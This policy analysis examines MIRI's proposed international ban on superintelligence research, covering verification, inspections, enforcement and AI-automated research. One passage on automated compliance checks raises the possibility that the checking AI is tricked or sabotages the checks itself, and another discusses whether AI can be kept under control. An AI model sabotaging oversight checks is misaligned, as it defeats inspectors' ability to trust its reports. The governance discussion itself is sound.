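Research that needs no special equipment is hard to restrict even when officials can recognise it, as the US government found with encryption. Until 1996 it controlled encryption software under the same export rules as weapons. Programmers released the software on the internet and printed the algorithms in books and on T-shirts, while companies complained that the rules forced them to sell weaker products abroad. Small AI experiments are similarly hard to contain. Training a frontier model is more like making a bomb, because it requires expensive equipment that inspectors can find. The precedents suggest that governments could keep new methods out of large training runs more easily than they could prevent their discovery.

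Governments also used nuclear secrecy and export controls to keep knowledge from rivals while their own scientists carried on. MIRI's proposed halt would require everyone to stop, including the states that enforce it. The biology pauses are a closer precedent, and they show that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own work. The guidelines from the 1975 Asilomar conference prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop certain experiments on the H5N1 virus for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. But none of the biology pauses lasted more than about three years, and the researchers expected to resume. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, in a field with far more money at stake.

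### Could governments abuse the controls?

The controls would also give governments new powers over citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the current course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. They suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

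The comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. For anyone who doubts that, a ban would create new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The safeguards also depend on the boundary of restricted research, which is unresolved. If officials can redefine which research is covered, their power to stop research is not narrow. China, which already restricts speech heavily, would be one of the two governments with a veto. The MIRI Technical Governance Team planned a separate post on the threat of authoritarianism, but its blog did not list one by September 2026.

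### Would a halt slow down safety research?

Some people who fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does still oppose a research ban. In its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, the nonprofit AI Futures Project recommends a controlled slowdown. In this scenario, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

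Plan A's rule on publication is almost the opposite of MIRI's. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would have to publish what they do in the data centres that train frontier models, including their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Safety researchers everywhere could then use and check the work. Governments would see it too, and could agree to ban whatever looked dangerous. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this process as the plan's main way of setting rules. Companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms, because they could not keep them secret.

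The AI Futures Project admits that openness would let a secret project use any new method as soon as someone published it. The damage would be limited if most improvements bring large gains only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the period they studied. It would be severe if someone discovered a method that needed few chips. Plan A is meant to reduce this danger by steering companies towards progress that comes from more computing power, and towards improvements that are hard to copy.

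The dispute over safety research is about what alignment researchers need most. A supporter of Plan A, commenting on MIRI's report, argued that besides time, the research benefits from computing power, money, talent and more capable models, which can help with the work and serve as experimental subjects. On this view, researchers should use the most capable models they can safely control. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that Plan A would give many people years of access to AIs at roughly human level.

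Alignment research could continue under MIRI's draft. Researchers could still study existing models, including many above the Strict Threshold, and retrain them within the post-training limit. They would lose the chance to study more capable models, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this is worth the risk. They argue that the first AIs to match humans may be unable to solve the hard problems of alignment quickly, and that more capable AIs would be more dangerous to build. Relying on AIs to solve alignment also requires them either to share their developers' aims or to do useful work while kept under control, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely.

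How long an agreement would last matters as much as whether such AIs are controllable. Researchers could make slow progress with today's models if it held for 30 years, but if it collapsed after five, they might face a renewed race having learned little about the systems developers were about to build. The supporter of Plan A reported that similar agreements often broke down in wargames, and cited this as a main reason to do as much safety work as possible while an agreement lasts. Wargames are weak evidence about real treaties, but past research pauses give little reason to expect an agreement to last for decades.

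### Exceptions for safety work

The draft already allows a compromise. The Coalition Technical Body could authorise training runs above the Strict Threshold for safety evaluations, and its Research Controls division could class an alignment project as Controlled instead of Banned. One commenter on MIRI's report imagined a government safety team asking the international body for more computing power. Independent researchers would confirm that the team needed it, and the body would provide a data centre. The main difference from Plan A would then be that safety researchers would have to apply for an exception under MIRI's draft, whereas Plan A would be designed around their work.

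That default could still slow them considerably. Either government could veto an exception, and a new alignment technique would have to be on the Whitelist before anyone could use it in a monitored run. Exceptions also affect who gets to work with the strongest AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI. But he warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise development, especially if it leaves room for safety research and for later approval of safe systems. A total shutdown avoids some of this problem, but it blocks research that the shutdown was meant to make time for. Plan A would try to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though a dangerous model could then leak from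 more places.

According to a report from the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity, through international coordination, to "pace" AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Slowing this research without slowing safety work would require telling the two apart. A company could try this on a small scale, for example by using a new model for safety work before allowing it into capabilities research. The company would face the same ambiguous cases as the Research Controls division but could settle them by itself, whereas the draft would give the United States and China each a veto.

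## Could a research ban be verified and enforced?

Even if governments agreed on what to ban, each would want proof that the others had stopped. That proof would be easier to get for chips, which inspectors can count and track, than for ideas. A new training method may be a few lines of code, or an idea its inventor has told no one. Testing it may take only a few chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

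### Watching researchers

The November draft therefore relies on watching people and organisations. Under Article IX, each country would assign a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Penalties should be proportionate and strong enough to deter violations, but the article doesn't specify what they should be. Scher and colleagues point out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 included fines and imprisonment. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

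The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If a team training a medical model found a better general training method, for instance, it would report the method, and the agency would contain the details and inform the Research Controls division. Article IX gives people who make such reports no protection from punishment, which could discourage them from coming forward.

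The article suggests three methods for international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields, track where these people are employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. If OpenAI switched to only building products from existing models, for example, the auditors would check that it had stopped trying to make better ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

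Incentives could help too. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and MIRI proposes funded positions in safer research for former AI developers.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think the number is small enough to make this practical, but their estimates depend heavily on who counts.

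| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common opinion and one interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists from six developers, rounded up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
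| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and students of an online course |

The estimate of 5,000 starts with the contributors that OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot listed for one model each. The total was 2,708, which was nearly doubled to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little detail. Contributor lists are a rough guide, because they can include people who did no algorithmic research and leave out people who did. The figure of "hundreds" is weaker still. It relies partly on David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. He was judging whom to put in charge of an expensive project, so inspectors could not use his number to estimate how many people could invent a better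 algorithm.

MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped their work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. The compute needed for a given capability would then take nearly 13 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of 4.2. This slowdown would help a great deal, but it would not be enough for a halt of several decades. Over that time, new people could also learn the skills, so the list of people to watch would have to grow.

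Inspectors would not have to catch everyone, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people expect to be caught.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's 2026 paper is the most detailed study of how to verify a research ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups working on their own. Each would leave different evidence. A company has employees, records and known data centres. A secret government project may also have employees, records and data centres, but hide them well. A small group may leave few traces, but would probably make slow progress unless it found a new approach to AI.

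Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need to run large tests, and the clusters these require are harder to hide from inspectors. A ban on all new training would be easier to verify than a ban on certain kinds, because inspectors would only need to tell training from inference rather than understand what each run was for.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, though a few of them prevent violations and do not detect them.

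| Target | Number | Easier to introduce | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work | Reliable lie detection |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Signed attestations, training for researchers | Automated code review that foreign inspectors can trust |
| Declared chips | 5 | None named | Monitoring of inference, checks on training data, chips that run only approved models |
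| Spread of models and methods | 3 | None named | Tests that can show a model is unable to do AI research |

**Review of training runs.** Inspectors, probably using software, would check the code of declared runs for unfamiliar methods, as they would under the draft's whitelist. This would stop someone who had secretly found a better algorithm on a small cluster from using it on a large declared one. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms, but it would do nothing about training on hidden chips.

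One way to check compliance would be to have an AI system read a high-risk organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors need not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the organisation submitted everything, that nobody could trick the AI, and that the AI was not sabotaging the checks itself.

Inspectors would interview researchers about whether they had done prohibited work since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests research into lie detection to make the answers more reliable, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be dependable for screening.

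**Attestations.** Five or more employees from different parts of an organisation would periodically sign a statement that no restricted research was under way or planned. American company executives already certify financial reports similarly, and face criminal penalties for lying. The method is inexpensive, and it makes restricted research harder to hide because more people must lie. Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

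Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects, and automated checks to work best in declared organisations. He is uncertain how easy verification would be. Most of the methods that are ready to use depend on people disclosing what they know, and most of the technical ones require the chip owner to cooperate, so the hardest case is a secret data centre whose staff disclose nothing.

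### Who could block an inspection?

Article X of the draft is meant to encourage people to report violations. It protects anyone who does so in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. Countries would have to prevent retaliation, treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they would block a report, and offer asylum and safe travel. Scher adds the option of large rewards, like those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft's notes are more cautious about payment, because governments may see it as bribing their citizens to defect.

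When there is credible evidence about a site, any member could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the host country and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors.

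But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. This is a serious weakness, because these are the countries most capable of running a secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, does not let the host country refuse. The same problem affects Article XI, which lets the Council rule on violations.

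Both sides could still gather evidence after a veto, because they would keep their own intelligence operations and the agreement would forbid members to interfere with satellites and other remote monitoring. Using the veto would also look suspicious. Satellite images and power use might then be enough to establish whether a country had a hidden data centre, but they would reveal very little about a hidden research group. Scher suggests search warrants issued by an international judge whom the host country had helped to appoint. This could take the decision away from the Council, but a major power might refuse to join on those terms, especially if the warrants covered military sites.

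### Hidden projects and small groups

In a November 2025 post on covert projects, MIRI replied to the worry about cheating. It mainly argues that leaders who believed ASI would kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and pay for better ones. It says they would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused, which it calls "verification at gunpoint".

MIRI's estimate of how many chips would escape monitoring is less reassuring, at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 10,000 of them in a single cluster could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. MIRI thinks the number of unmonitored chips would probably be too low to matter much, and would fall as chips wore out. That seems reasonable if many owners each hold a few, but much less so if a government holds most of them.

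Work outside deep learning would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues admit that it might involve only a few people with common hardware. Inspectors would depend on informants or luck to find such a group, because it would buy no unusual equipment and might never need a monitored cluster. However, few such groups would be likely to succeed.

After years of secrecy, governments might also have no idea how far a hidden project could have got. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with the same number of chips and see what it achieves. MIRI is undecided about this because the shadow project might itself create something dangerous.

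### States outside the agreement

Inspections would not cover a country that never signed the agreement. In a second post, MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their allies could deny such a country AI chips and the machines to make them. Members would get access to shared computing power, while outsiders would face trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. The ban on assisting restricted research would also apply abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement could still be arrested.

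This argument is stronger for chips than for knowledge. MIRI concedes that a few experts who relocated could make a large difference, and that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power. It expects that a country with few chips would need many years to do this, but that depends on how fast research can progress at small scale, which is uncertain.

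MIRI compares the problem to nuclear proliferation and cites the sanctions against North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea built the bomb despite the sanctions. The world could tolerate that failure, but if MIRI is right about ASI, a single failure to enforce a research ban would be fatal. Sanctions that only delay a determined government would then be inadequate unless the coalition used the extra time to make ASI safe or was prepared to use force.

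### From sanctions to force

The draft allows force after a series of milder steps. A country that suspects another member of a violation would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

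Article XII covers measures such as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes to disable hardware. Except in an emergency, these would be a last resort after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state would need credible evidence that someone was developing ASI or about to start. It would have to state its targets and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and avoid territorial conquest or regime change. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the action, but the state would not need its approval beforehand.

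Restricted research is among the violations that can justify such an attack, but the article lists only physical objects as targets, not researchers. Destroying a cluster would stop a training run but would not erase an algorithm, and a research group with a few ordinary computers might offer no useful military target. Coalition forces could remove the chips needed to exploit a discovery, but they would be attacking computing infrastructure because of what its owners knew. Arrests, travel bans and job offers seem better suited to researchers, though these require the cooperation of the country where the researchers live or travel.

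Another problem would be getting reliable evidence of a violation. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and such programmes should leave far more physical evidence than a new algorithm. It would also be hard to know when to end enforcement, because inspectors can confirm that a country has surrendered its chips but not that its scientists have forgotten a method.

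### When AI does the research

Interviews, employment records and the threat of prison all depend on people, rather than AI models, doing the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing ASI. The draft would therefore let people keep running them, with monitoring aimed mainly at training.

That assumption already looks doubtful. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026). Models can also do more of the work that research requires. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later.

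The 26 percent figure does not measure how much faster research became. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Still, a treaty that assumes models contribute little to research would need revision.

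A ban would have to cover research done by AI models as well as by people. Companies already scan users' requests for signs of bioweapons work, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scans covered everything would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests. Another option is to let chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet show reliably that a model is incapable of AI research. Constant surveillance of AI systems does raise fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

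Inference is also easier to hide than training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best open models take up about one terabyte, so such a model could run on sixteen H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A cluster of that size is just small enough to escape monitoring. If the model could do AI research on its own, a hidden project would not need to recruit scarce experts.

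A government also could not solve the problem by ordering a company to delete the model, because training creates many copies on many chips and the developer could have kept another. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He concludes that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, and classifies its development as almost impossible to reverse. He considers a failure of research restrictions difficult to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections could later allow them.

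Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to halt AI, including the spread of chips, better algorithms and war between the United States and China. He admits that nobody knows when it will be too late, so he recommends acting early. That uncertainty also makes his warning hard to test, since someone could say at any time that the option was about to disappear. But most of his proposals would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt. It could track chips, develop ways to monitor them and exchange information with rivals. It could also require companies to report how far they had automated AI research, instead of relying on the figures they chose to publish.
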